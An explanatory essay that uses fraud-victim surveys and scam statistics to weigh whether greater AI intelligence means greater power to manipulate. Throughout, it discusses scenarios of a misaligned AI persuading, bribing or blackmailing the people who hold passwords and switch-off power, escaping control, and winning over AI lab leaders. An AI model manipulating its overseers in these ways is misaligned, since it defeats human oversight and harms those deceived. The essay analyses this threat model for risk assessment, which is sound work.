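# What fraud victimology implies about superhuman persuasion as a threat model

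## What superhuman persuasion means and how fraud can test it

Superhuman persuasion is the ability to change what people believe or do more effectively than the best human persuaders. It appears mostly in writing about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), as part of a threat model, which is an account of who or what could do harm, by what means, and through which weaknesses. An AI system whose goals had drifted from those of its developers would still depend on people, because people hold the passwords, approve the payments, sign off the safety audits and can switch the machine off. If the system could persuade those people through conversation, it could get past every safeguard that depends on a human decision.

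How seriously to take superhuman persuasion depends largely on the proportional claim, which holds that greater intelligence brings correspondingly greater power to manipulate. On this view, if a good swindler can talk some people out of their savings, a far cleverer mind could talk nearly everybody out of nearly anything. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether that follows, and AI companies differ on whether to plan for such manipulation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed persuasion as one of four categories of catastrophic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that act on their own. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the change. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for "harmful manipulation", but Google marks it as exploratory and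 calls the research nascent.

### Claims of different strength

People who warn of superhuman persuasion can mean different things by it. The most modest claim is that AI persuades better than the best humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found this to be true in text conversations when they compared AI with champion debaters and professional fundraisers. This claim is only about how AI ranks against humans, so it could be true of a system that fails to persuade most of the people it talks to.

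A stronger claim, the proportional claim, is that the advantage keeps growing as intelligence grows, with no plateau somewhere above the level of a good salesman. A single contest between one generation of AI models and one group of humans cannot establish this. That requires either a comparison of persuaders whose abilities differ widely or a good account of what limits persuasion.

The strongest claim about superhuman persuasion is that a sufficiently intelligent system could move almost anyone to do almost anything. OpenAI's 2023 framework came close to this in its top risk level, "Critical", which covered models that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that runs against their own interest. OpenAI thought such a model would be a weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets. It placed help with typical scams two levels lower, under "Medium", where a model is only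 about as persuasive as ordinary human writing or an ordinary person in conversation.

None of these claims implies the next stronger one. AI might become more persuasive than every human and then stop improving, because listeners can only be persuaded so far. Or its lead might keep growing, but more and more slowly, as its success rate approaches 40%, which is far short of persuading almost anyone. Threat models also differ in how strong a claim they require. A campaign to tilt an election can work with a modest edge over human campaigners if it reaches enough voters. A plan that depends on one particular engineer handing over a key requires something close to the strongest claim to be true, at least for that engineer.

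### Why look at fraud

*Victimization of Persons by Fraud* (Titus, Heinzelmann and Boyle, 1995) defines personal fraud as deliberate deception with promises of goods, services or other financial benefits that do not exist or that the offender never meant to provide. This definition centres on false promises, but many scams use threats, such as when a caller poses as a tax collector, and some aim at passwords instead of cash. Titus and his colleagues themselves asked respondents about offenders who had posed as police or bank officials. A broader definition is more useful here, so "fraud" and "scam" will both mean deliberate deception that gets a person to hand over money or information.

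Fraud victimology is the study of whom fraudsters defraud, how they do it and what the consequences are. Hanoch, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *The Scammers’ Psychological Warfare*, list some of its questions: what makes some people more susceptible than others, what mechanisms scammers use, which kinds of education reduce compliance, and how to get more victims to report. They describe the psychological research on these questions as only just emerging, so it is unlikely to offer settled answers yet. But the field has records of real attempts to manipulate people, which AI researchers can hardly produce themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists ethical concerns among the obstacles to testing manipulation in realistic settings. No ethics committee would let a psychologist try to take people's savings to measure how often it works. Fraudsters try to do this every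 day, and some of the results are recorded in surveys, court files and bank records.

Fraud victims can lose far more than participants in persuasion experiments. When Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI persuasion with real money, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity. The BBB Institute for Marketplace Trust's *2025 BBB Scam Tracker Risk Report* (2026), which draws on more than 146,000 scam reports from the United States and Canada, gives a median loss of $5,000 for investment and cryptocurrency scams. Fraud victims also acted against their own interest. Opinion experiments can't test that part of the strongest claim, because a participant who changes her mind about a policy gives nothing up. The scammer usually begins as a stranger with no real authority over the target, so he has to rely on words and staging.

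Scammers also mix methods that experimenters tend to study separately. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, treats persuasion (convincing users to adopt beliefs or take actions) and relationship-seeking (getting users to treat the system as a social partner) as separate capabilities, but notes that an AI system might use rapport or lies to persuade. A long romance scam combines persuasion, relationship-seeking and lies on the same person.

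Fraud also differs from the AI threat model in other ways. Fraudsters want money, whereas an AI system in a catastrophe scenario would need access, silence or a signature. People may guard these more carefully than their savings, because colleagues and procedures act as checks, or less carefully, because the loss would not be their own. Fraudsters also have many potential targets. A fraudster with 10,000 phone numbers can hang up on anyone who sounds doubtful, so his low success rate reveals little about whether he could persuade one particular person if he had a year to try. His victims are also self-selected, because they stayed on the line, whereas an official whom an AI system needed to persuade would not be. Some AI scenarios are closer to ordinary fraud, however, because persuading any one of several hundred employees would be enough.

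Titus and colleagues found that fraud attempts succeeded more often when the target knew, or knew of, the offender. Scams by strangers may therefore understate how persuasive an AI assistant could be to an engineer who has worked with it every day for a year.

The most serious limitation is that fraud records cover only the human range of ability, because until very recently every swindler was human. Any conclusion about greater ability is an extrapolation. The records can still provide evidence on whether differences in skill within the human range matter much, and on what stops the targets who do not pay. If skilled swindlers do far better than clumsy ones using the same scam on similar people, the proportional claim gains some support. If both do about equally well, defenders of the claim need to explain why ability should start to matter only above the human level.

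### From contact to payment

A scam has to pass through several stages before anyone loses money. Exposure means a scam attempt reaches the target. Engagement means the target replies or stays in contact. Compliance means the target does what the scammer asks, such as paying or giving information. The amount lost comes after compliance.

*Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) measures the middle of this chain, using a survey of 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau. Of these, 47% had not engaged, 30% had engaged without losing money, and 23% had engaged and lost money, so about 43% of those who engaged lost money. These rates describe people who recognised a scam and reported it, so they can't be applied to the general public, but the differences between types of scam are still informative. Among people who reported fake tax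 demands, 15% had engaged and 3% had lost money. For online purchase scams, the figures were 84% and 47%. People who reported online purchase scams were therefore almost six times as likely to have engaged, and those who engaged were a little under three times as likely to have lost money.

For a scammer working through a list, the stages multiply:

takings = contacts × engagement rate × compliance rate × average loss

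The engagement rate is the share of contacts who respond, and the compliance rate is the share of those responders who do as the scammer asks. Their product is susceptibility, the chance that a person complies once exposed. If a target tries to pay but the bank blocks the transfer, the target is still counted as complying, with a loss of zero. Such cases are not rare. In the survey by DeLiema and colleagues, a fifth of those who engaged said that an organisation had stepped in or tried to, and about half of that group kept their money.

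The BBB Institute for Marketplace Trust ranks scams by a similar product. Its index multiplies a scam type's share of all reports by the share of those reports that include a loss and by the type's median loss relative to the overall median. Investment scams made up 1.4% of reports in 2025 and online purchase scams 28.4%, yet investment scams scored three times as high because the losses were larger. The median suits a ranking of typical harm, but the average is the right figure for measuring takings, since a few enormous losses can supply much of a fraudster's income. The median loss among the worst tenth of investment cases was $82,100.

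Suppose a scammer sends 100,000 messages (all the numbers in this example are invented). Two percent of the recipients reply, and 5% of those 2,000 conversations end in a payment. If the 100 victims pay an average of $1,000 each, the scammer takes $100,000. Hiring a better talker who doubles the share of conversations that end in a payment to 10% would raise his takings to $200,000, but so would keeping the old talker and sending 200,000 messages. A rise in total fraud losses after the arrival of AI is therefore weak evidence that AI persuades better, because cheaper messages would produce the same rise. Hackenburg and colleagues make a related point that, in mass persuasion generally, messages tend to differ much more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are.

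The factors also affect one another. Suppose a scammer sends 100,000 messages, and a cleverer opening raises the reply rate from 2% to 10%, but the 8,000 extra people who reply are warier and only 1% of them pay. The number of victims rises from 100 to 180, while the compliance rate (the share of repliers who pay) falls from 5% to 1.8%. Someone who looked only at the compliance rate would conclude that the scammer had become less persuasive.

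### How much room a better persuader has

A compliance rate cannot exceed 100%, so if a fraction *p* of targets already complies, even a perfect persuader can multiply the number who comply by at most 1/*p*. A rate of 50% can at most double, while a rate of 1% can in principle rise a hundredfold. In the invented example, one contact in a thousand ended in a payment, so perfect persuasion at both stages would have brought in a thousand times as much money if the average loss had stayed the same.

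Real scams differ greatly in this respect. The shares below come from the BBB Institute for Marketplace Trust and combine engagement with compliance. The last column is 1/*p*.

| Scam type | Reports that include a loss | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit product | 90.5% | 1.1 times |
| Investment or cryptocurrency | 77.4% | 1.3 times |
| Employment | 13.3% | 7.5 times |
| Phishing | 6.6% | 15 times |
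| Debt collection | 4.8% | 21 times |

The table overstates how often scams work, probably by more for some types than for others. Shoppers tend to discover that a store is fake only after they have paid and the goods fail to arrive, whereas people who receive a phishing message can recognize it and report it without being harmed. In the general population, the success rates at the top of the table almost certainly have more room to rise than these figures suggest.

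Headroom, the room left for a rate to rise, affects how to read any comparison between persuaders. An increase from 1% to 2% doubles the rate but adds only one percentage point (pp), while an increase from 50% to 60% adds 10 pp but raises the rate by only a fifth. The same difficulty arises in opinion experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 pp among people who initially agreed rather little with the position and 3.7 pp among those who already agreed with much of it. They suggest that the second group may have had less room to move.

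The hundredfold figure is only an arithmetic limit, and whether any persuader could get near it depends on why the other 99 people did not pay. Some may not have read past the first line, some may have had no money to send, and some may have seen the same scam before. Better arguments would not make the first two groups pay, and might have little effect on the third. Anyone who thinks a superhuman persuader could move almost anyone has to believe that the right words would have overcome most refusals.

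### What could explain a payment

A target may pay because of the persuader's ability, the target's own traits, or the situation and the structure of the scam. Scam structure means the designed sequence of pretext, isolation, pressure, small steps and payment route. The proportional claim is mainly about the persuader's ability, so it matters a great deal how much the other two factors contribute.

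If success depends mostly on the swindler's ability, swindlers who use the same script on similar people should have very different success rates, and a much more capable persuader should do much better. If it depends mostly on the victim's traits, the same people should fall for many different scams while others resist nearly all of them. A superhuman persuader would then gain mainly by finding susceptible people faster, and would run out of them. Finding them faster would harm the public but would be of limited use to an AI system that needed to persuade one particular official.

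The remaining possibility is that ordinary people comply when the circumstances are right. The British consumer organisation Which? interviewed 20 people who had made payments to scammers and found that many had been unusually stressed, tired or distracted at the time. Titus and colleagues found that 71% of the appliance and car repair frauds their respondents described had succeeded, against 13% of "free prize" offers. Crooked mechanics probably succeed more often because they already have the car and the customer, who came looking for them, cannot check the work, rather than because they are more persuasive. In a commentary for *Psychological Science in the Public Interest*, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms*, Jacob Stanley and David Smith of Temple University call for the field to move beyond static profiles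 of "at-risk" people and study how people, environments and technologies combine to create moments that a scammer can exploit.

These causes are hard to separate in practice. DeLiema and colleagues found that people who had nobody to discuss the offer with were more likely to lose money. Living alone might count as a trait of the target, while being alone on the afternoon of the call is part of the situation. But fraudsters also script their calls so that the target tells no one, which makes isolation part of the scam's structure, and a skilled talker will be better at getting the target to comply. The correlation between isolation and loss is consistent with all of these explanations. To distinguish them, a researcher has to hold some causes fixed while varying another, for instance by sending the same fake scam to many people or by giving different persuaders the same task.

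Even if research clearly showed that a fraud's success depends mostly on its structure, the proportional claim could still be partly right. A very intelligent system might be better at designing the structure and choosing the targets than swindlers who have learned by trial and error. The dispute would then be about planning rather than eloquence, and about whether the system could obtain what a staged deception needs, such as a believable identity, a working phone line and a bank account that will accept the money.

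## Arguments that intelligence does or does not bring power to manipulate

Most arguments about the proportional claim predate good measurements of AI persuasion, so they rely on comparisons with gifted people, other animals and games. They still matter for the fraud evidence because they lead to different predictions about swindlers' results.

### Why intelligence might bring it

The best-known version of this idea is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists six "superpowers" that could help an AI system take control of the world. Social manipulation is one of them, along with hacking, long-range strategy and making money. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, the system would use manipulation to escape human control, win support and get people to do what it wanted. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only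 if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, which is a much higher bar than outdoing the best human persuader.

Bostrom suggests that a system with one strong skill, such as AI research, could use it to build the skills it lacked, including social ones. Persuasive skill would then be a by-product of general intelligence, but only if there is a much higher level of it to reach. In noughts and crosses, no amount of intelligence will beat a careful opponent, because careful play always forces at least a draw. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the ceiling on persuasive skill is low, as in noughts and crosses, or very high, as in chess.

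People who expect a high ceiling on persuasion often point to exceptional humans. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, a short online essay, describes how the FBI negotiator Chris Voss got two armed bank robbers to surrender using only a phone. The essay suggests that an AI system might make a hostile person cooperative in minutes. One reader replied that robbers surrounded by police usually do best by surrendering, so Voss had persuaded them to act in their own interest. That is a good reply, since a swindler has to persuade people to act against theirs.

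The essay's other example involving prisons and police, the drug lord Joaquín Guzmán running his business from a Mexican jail, is even weaker because Guzmán had suitcases of cash for the guards. Another reader offered a closer match in Sergey Nechayev, a nineteenth-century Russian revolutionary who won over enough of his prison guards to contact a terrorist group outside. The guards who helped him risked severe punishment, so this looks like persuasion against self-interest, though Nechayev had years to work on the same few men.

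Feats like these would matter more if one system could combine them. No single salesman, politician or cult leader can persuade most people, but perhaps most people are susceptible to somebody, and a system that had learned every style could pick the right one for each target. How much this would help depends on how much overlap there is between the people each style works on. Suppose ten great persuaders can each win over 20% of the public (these numbers are invented). If their successes are independent, a system that could use all ten styles would win over about 89% of people, because the share who resist all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. If all ten win over the same 20%, combining them gains nothing. The 89% also assumes that the system picks the right style straight away, or that a target who has seen through nine approaches is still listening to the tenth.

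A system might find the right style by simulation. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay about how AI could gain power, argues that a system able to simulate a person accurately could try many arguments on the simulation and then use whichever worked best. A cruder version sorts people into groups and records which arguments work on each. The full version needs a great deal of data about the target, and small errors in the simulation may compound over a long conversation, as they do in weather forecasts. It may also add little if people are similar enough that a hundred or so rough types would capture most of the benefit. Another commenter doubts that choosing the right arguments is a large part of persuasion, citing Charles Manson, who controlled his followers partly with drugs and power games.

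A system could also learn from real conversations if it could tell which attempts had worked. For most kinds of persuasion, that information is slow and noisy, because it takes months to find out whether a change of opinion has lasted. Sales and fraud are exceptions, where the persuader soon knows whether the target has paid.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, forecast in October 2023 that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. If that is right, a system could be dangerously persuasive without being a superintelligence. The forecast looks right for the most modest kind of superhuman persuasion, since AI was more persuasive than expert humans across the 18,978 text conversations that *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) describes.

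Writers on AI risk also cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who role-played a confined AI in private text chats and talked some volunteers into letting it out. Others argue that if cognitive decline in old age makes people easier to deceive, a wide enough gap in intelligence might make anyone easy to deceive.

### Why it might not

The computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked the proportional claim in a review of *Superintelligence*, which *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Bostrom argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis points out that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to relate to people as people relate to mice, but Davis asks whether the relationship might be more like that of an elephant to a mouse. The objection works well against the claim that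 intelligence brings power in general, but it is less useful on the question of manipulation, because mice have no language in which anyone could persuade them.

If persuasive skill had a high ceiling, some people should succeed at persuasion repeatedly in unrelated settings, as the best chess players beat nearly everyone they play. Sceptics see no clear record of such people. Famous politicians usually rose to power once or twice, in one country, at a moment that suited them. Hypnotists depend on willing subjects. Salespeople need some skill, but sceptics think that beyond a fairly low level, the best sellers are those who find the right audience and make many attempts.

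People who think persuasive ability has a high ceiling reply that intelligence predicts success in almost every field, and that luck alone cannot explain a political career like Lyndon Johnson's. Nobody rates persuaders the way chess federations rate players, so the lack of a record is weak evidence either way. The claim about salespeople is easier to check, and fraudsters' records are a good way to check it.

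The blogger nostalgebraist raised a similar doubt about cults. He thought an AI system might match L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but was sceptical that it could build a cult attractive to people who normally have no interest in joining one. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that the burden of proof lies with anyone who thinks an ability stops at the most extreme case seen so far. Alexander also thought Hubbard was far from the most extreme case, and gave the example of Hitler, who joined a party with 55 members and went on to rule Germany.

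Alexander is probably right about the burden of proof, since it would be a strange coincidence if the ceiling on persuasive ability sat exactly at the best human so far. But we can't infer from this how far above that human the ceiling is. Hitler's example is also less impressive as persuasion than it first looks. The Nazi party's best result in a free national election was 37% of the vote, in July 1932, during a depression and with newspapers and street fighters behind its leader.

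Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argue that some tasks have a high level of error that no ability can remove, because the outcome depends partly on chance, and that humans already perform close to the limit. They also doubt that tests can show whether AI could talk anyone into something dangerous when participants give up nothing, or only a bonus that many people would happily give to charity.

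Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are unsure how much to allow for human weaknesses such as limited patience. In fraud, that allowance could be very large, because a human swindler gets tired and can manage only so many conversations, while an AI system could keep thousands going for months.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, says that events are already falsifying the prediction. It cites a study in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates when it had personal information about its opponents. It also cites suicides linked to chatbots and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after conversations with one. The debates are weak evidence here, because people lose nothing by changing their minds in one. The deaths are far more serious, and they suggest that conversations with a chatbot can contribute to terrible harm. But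 the prediction is comparative, and those cases include no human persuader to compare the chatbots with.

Another objection is that a system, however clever, can use only the information it receives and the words it can send. A chess program far better than any human would probably still lose to a decent club player if it started with half its pieces. A limit on how much text or other information a persuader can deliver in a given time is one such handicap, and few people would expect ten words to make a contented homeowner give away the house. Text also leaves out much of what people use to influence one another. An employer can offer a job, and a mother will be visibly sad if her son forgets her birthday, but a person who tires of a chatbot can close the laptop.

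This objection seems strong against a system limited to a five-minute text conversation. It is much weaker against assistants that talk to the same people every day and can produce voices and images. Human scammers also achieve a lot through narrow channels. In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer builds a friendship or romance over weeks, largely by text message, and then steers the target into a fake investment.

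In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are hard to persuade because they are much less gullible than most of us suppose. He reasons that communication could not have lasted if speakers had regularly exploited listeners, because the listeners would have stopped paying attention. People therefore compare what they hear with what they already believe, look for signs that the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and tend to reject surprising claims when those signs are missing. Mercier thinks this is why propaganda and advertising mostly fail with people who were not already inclined to agree.

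A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argued that evolution should have left human skill at persuasion much closer to the limit than skill at mathematics, because persuading others has probably affected how many children people had for a very long time, while mathematical skill has not. AI would then overtake people in mathematics long before it did in persuasion, roughly the reverse of what Altman's forecast would suggest. The commenter was not sure of this, because AI already wrote good courtroom arguments and effective posts on a forum where people invite others to change their minds. Another reader replied that such a forum attracts people who expect careful argument to move them.

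Mercier's theory is compatible with a lot of fraud. A caller can fake a bank's phone number, and a website can copy the bank's logo, so a target may weigh the evidence sensibly and still reach the wrong conclusion. The theory fits badly with a fraudster who persuades most people to pay without giving them a good reason for trust.

### Whether a slight advantage is enough

An AI system might be able to gain power through persuasion even if persuasive ability has a low ceiling. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that human dictators have taken over countries, and argues that an AI system could back a range of ambitious people and put more effort into those who made progress. It could wait years for a crisis, and with many candidates, bad luck for one would not matter much. The essay adds that some people have already damaged their lives after developing delusions in conversation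 with chatbots, so at least some adults are open to this sort of influence.

The essay began as a reply to a friend who thought there was "mostly an efficient market for power". The friend argued that people notice new tricks and push back, whereas software stays vulnerable until someone repairs it. The essay answers that societies have often failed to push back in time, particularly during crises. Neither the friend nor the essay offers much evidence about how quickly people adapt to new forms of manipulation. Fraud could provide some, because scams change and the public learns about them.

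The essay also suggests a plan to win over one of the few people who run leading AI companies, whose models write code and talk to users worldwide. This plan needs much more than a slight advantage, and the support for it is mostly a guess that people who build AI are inclined to trust AI.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as persuasion. People who find superhuman persuasion obviously possible sometimes include bribery and blackmail, which change what the target stands to gain or lose. Persuasion changes what the target believes or feels about those stakes. If an AI system pays a technician a million dollars for a password, anyone else with a million dollars could have done the same.

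Many scams use fake bribes or fake threats, which count as persuasion because a nonexistent lottery prize or a fake arrest warrant works only if the target believes in it. Blackmail with real compromising photographs is different, and its success is little evidence that the blackmailer is persuasive. An AI could therefore be dangerous without being persuasive, since one that could earn money or break into private files might get a password through real bribes or blackmail.

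### How AI companies classify the risk

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but not persuasion. OpenAI also lists research categories, which could cause severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. Persuasion is not among the current categories named in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which include self-replicating models and nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI addresses persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, through limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and through investigations of misuse.

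OpenAI said it made the change because persuasion risks do not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepts that society has to provide much of the answer to persuasive AI, but does not think this excuses OpenAI. The criticism has some force, because a model that reached the old "Critical" level, able to turn almost anyone against their own interests, would surely be capable of severe harm. Leaving persuasion out makes more sense if OpenAI considers such a model very unlikely, or expects to notice the danger in some other way.

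The framework may change again. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it after a model called Astra came near the critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI was still linking to the April 2025 framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met that threshold.

Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. In Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a representative of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said it had developed new tests for this. As of July 2026, the latest version of the framework on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page is 3.1, from April. Under that version, a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change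 beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, enough that one could reasonably expect additional severe harm.

Google recommends the same level of protection against theft for such a model as for one that gives serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but less than for a model that could automate AI research. It goes no further because it expects harm from manipulation to develop relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. In practice, Google and OpenAI disagree less than their lists suggest, since both expect much of the defence to come from outside the framework.

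Google also treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which a person uses the model to manipulate others. An AI system that manipulated its own overseers would fall under the framework's section on misalignment, which covers models that act against their developers' intentions. The threshold there concerns a model's awareness of its situation and its ability to get around oversight, and does not mention persuasion. Even Google, which lists manipulation, therefore has no separate threshold for the scenario that worries Bostrom.

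### What each argument predicts about fraud

| Argument | What fraud records should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| The proportional claim | Abler swindlers do much better with the same script and similar targets, and the gap does not shrink near the top |
| A system could combine the strengths of exceptional persuaders | Different scams catch different people, and few people resist them all |
| A system could simulate the target | Tailored scams do much better than generic ones, and more detailed tailoring keeps helping |
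| AI will overtake people at persuasion early | AI systems with no great general intelligence already match or beat skilled human scammers |
| Nobody persuades at will across settings | Takings depend mainly on the number and choice of targets, and successful swindlers lose their edge when they switch scams |
| Cults and similar schemes cannot win over the uninterested | Victims mostly wanted something like the offer before the scammer arrived |
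| Humans are already near the limit | AI scammers get no more from each target than trained humans do, given equal time |
| The channel limits the persuader | Success rises with the length and richness of contact, and brief text exchanges rarely bring in large sums |
| People are vigilant | Most targets refuse, and scams work best where checking is hard or the signs of trust are fake |
| A slight advantage is enough | Scams with low success rates still take large sums, and new scripts earn well before the public adapts |

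Some results would fit more than one row of the table. If most people refuse most scams, they may be vigilant, or human swindlers may not be very good. Tailored scams might do better because the scammer was clever, or because he had bought stolen data that any competent caller could have used. Surveys of victims can begin to show whether the same people fall for different scams, which is a more useful test of combining persuaders.

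## Surveys: who reports being defrauded

In November 2025, the European Union's agency for fundamental rights asked 26,453 people whether anyone had ever tricked them, by email or instant message, into sending money, paying for something or giving away personal data (FRA, 2026). Of those asked, 24% said yes, and 37% of those victims had fallen for more than one type of scam, such as a fake shop and a fake relative in trouble.

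That is more overlap than chance would produce. If falling for one of the survey's eight types of fraud had no bearing on falling for another, the rates for each type imply that about a third of people would be victims and only about one victim in six would have fallen for two or more. Most victims still reported a single type. Part of the overlap may come from the way FRA counted, since a fake banker who sells a fake investment counts as two types. Another part may come from people who spend more time online and so meet more scams of every sort. The figures don't fit the idea that a small gullible group falls for everything, or the full independence assumed in the example of the ten great persuaders.

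The overlap is much greater among people who pay scammers often. In *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) surveyed households whose envelopes to fraudsters had been intercepted by US postal inspectors. Of 823 respondents aged 60 or over, almost half had fallen for at least two of five types of scam in the past year, and the average respondent reported 7.6 incidents.

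Koning and colleagues surveyed nearly 3,000 people in the Netherlands for *Risk factors for fraud victimization* (2024) and tested whether demographics, personality, health, internet habits and knowledge of fraud predicted who had been defrauded. They found no clear profile of the people most at risk, although low self-control, a non-Western immigrant background and frequent internet use were linked to higher risk.

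### Age, income and education

Population surveys mostly show fraud victimization peaking in middle age or earlier, though many people picture victims as elderly. *The Scammers’ Psychological Warfare*, a review by Hanoch and colleagues, cites Keith Anderson's analysis of a 2017 survey for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which found the highest rate at ages 35 to 54. British figures peaked at 45 to 54. In the FRA survey, the worst-hit group was people aged 25 to 39, 30% of whom had fallen for online fraud, compared with 19% of those aged 55 and over. But 13% of the older group used neither email nor instant messaging, so the scams in question couldn't reach them. Among the rest, the rate was about 22%.

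Older people also seem more likely to fall for a scam once it reaches them. *Financial Exploitation of the Elderly in a Consumer Context* (Holtfreter, Reisig and colleagues, 2014) draws on interviews with 2,000 people aged 60 and over in Arizona and Florida. People aged 80 and over were the least likely to report a fraud attempt in the past year, but among people who did report one, about 30% of those aged 80 and over had become victims, compared with 21% of those aged 60 to 72. Elderly victims also tend to lose more. In complaints to the FTC in 2024, the median loss was $1,450 for people aged 80 and over and about $450 to $500 for people aged 20 to 59.

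Survey results on income are inconsistent. Hanoch and colleagues report that Britons in households with incomes of £50,000 were almost twice as likely to report fraud as those in households below £10,000. They also cite a study of more than 4,200 Chinese adults that found more victims among the better paid. Another survey found the same rate, 17%, at the bottom and the top of the income scale. The Dutch survey found no relationship between income and fraud.

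Findings on education are just as mixed. Hanoch and colleagues review studies in which educated people report more fraud, less fraud and about the same amount, but lean towards the view that educated people are defrauded more often. A Chinese survey, *The role of social-psychological factors of victimity on victimization of online fraud*, instead found that younger and less educated people were more likely to be victims.

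### More attempts or less resistance

If educated people report more fraud, they may be easier to fool, or scammers may reach more of them. Most surveys can't show which explanation is right, because they count victims but not failed attempts.

Even a survey that asks about both encountering fraud and losing money to it can mislead readers. The European Commission's *Survey on "Scams and fraud experienced by consumers"* (2020) is based on 28,239 telephone interviews. According to EU Reporter's *#ConsumerSummit2020* (2020), 56% of respondents had come across at least one scam in the previous two years, but the Commission estimates that only 13% of adults had lost money. Hanoch and colleagues cite this survey as evidence that better-educated and better-off Europeans are more often victims, but the Commission counts getting a fake lottery email and deleting it as "experiencing" fraud. People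 in financial difficulty experienced fraud less often than others but were more likely to lose money to it, so they can look safer or more vulnerable depending on which figure one uses.

Holtfreter and colleagues asked older Americans about both fraud attempts and losses, so losses can be compared with attempts. The attempt rates below are calculated from the counts in their tables, which cover about three-quarters of the sample.

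| Education | Faced an attempt in the past year | Victims among those who faced one | Victims among everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No high-school diploma | 55% | 30.2% | 16.6% |
| High-school diploma | 44% | 25.6% | 11.3% |
| Some college | 53% | 24.8% | 13.1% |
| College degree | 58% | 24.8% | 14.5% |
| Graduate school | 62% | 21.6% | 13.4% |

Of every 1,000 people whose education ended with a high-school diploma, scammers reach 440, and 25.6% of those, or 113, become victims. Scammers reach 620 of every 1,000 people who went to graduate school, and although only 21.6% of those become victims, that is 134 people. If a survey measured only losses, postgraduates would seem easier to fool. But if scammers had reached only 440 of the postgraduates, 95 would have become victims, fewer than among the high-school graduates.

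None of the differences in victimisation between education levels is statistically significant, so the table is more useful as an illustration of the trap than as a measurement. People without a diploma are also an exception to the pattern, because they faced more attempts than high-school graduates and fell for them more often. They therefore have the highest victimisation rate.

"Faced an attempt" is also a crude measure, because it counts someone who gets one scam call a year the same as someone who gets two hundred. If educated people receive more attempts each, they resist any single attempt better than the table suggests. But the table could also overstate their resistance, because people can report an attempt only if they recognise it. Suppose two people each throw away ten fraudulent letters, and only the better-educated one realises what they were. Only she will report an attempt,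 so her group will look more resistant than it is.

Other studies have also found that educated people are more exposed to fraud. Koning and colleagues modelled exposure and susceptibility separately and found that more educated people were more exposed to six kinds of fraud, including investment fraud, fake prizes and phishing. Holtfreter and colleagues found that the odds of facing an attempt rose by about 13% with each step up in education, after controlling for shopping habits, self-control and other demographics.

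### Temperament, money trouble and beliefs

Low self-control is the trait most consistently associated with reporting fraud in these surveys. The association appeared in the Dutch survey, in an earlier Dutch survey of more than 6,000 people, and in an analysis of more than 11,000 internet users that Hanoch and colleagues describe. The explanation seems obvious, since scammers press their targets to act quickly and impulsive people are more likely to comply.

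Part of the risk, though, comes from exposure. In the survey by Holtfreter and colleagues, people with low self-control faced more fraud attempts. Among those who had faced one, low self-control predicted losses only in shopping fraud. Shopping habits mattered more. People who had bought something from an unfamiliar telemarketer had about three times the odds of reporting a fraud attempt, perhaps because buying once attracts more callers.

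Evidence on risk-taking is weaker. Anderson's FTC analysis found more victims among people who were very willing to take risks, but several other studies found no link. Among the mail-fraud victims, DeLiema and colleagues found that each additional point on a five-point scale of willingness to take financial risks was associated with 14% more incidents. People who had recently bought both lottery tickets and scratch cards reported about 50% more incidents than those who had bought neither.

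Lonelier respondents in the same survey reported more fraud, with a 46% increase for each point on a three-point scale. But living with others, seeing friends and family, and asking trusted people for financial advice gave no detectable protection. DeLiema and colleagues suggest that victims may not tell others about the offers. Education made no difference to the number of incidents. All the characteristics together accounted for 23% of the variation between respondents. The rest could reflect circumstances, the scams themselves, chance and bad memory.

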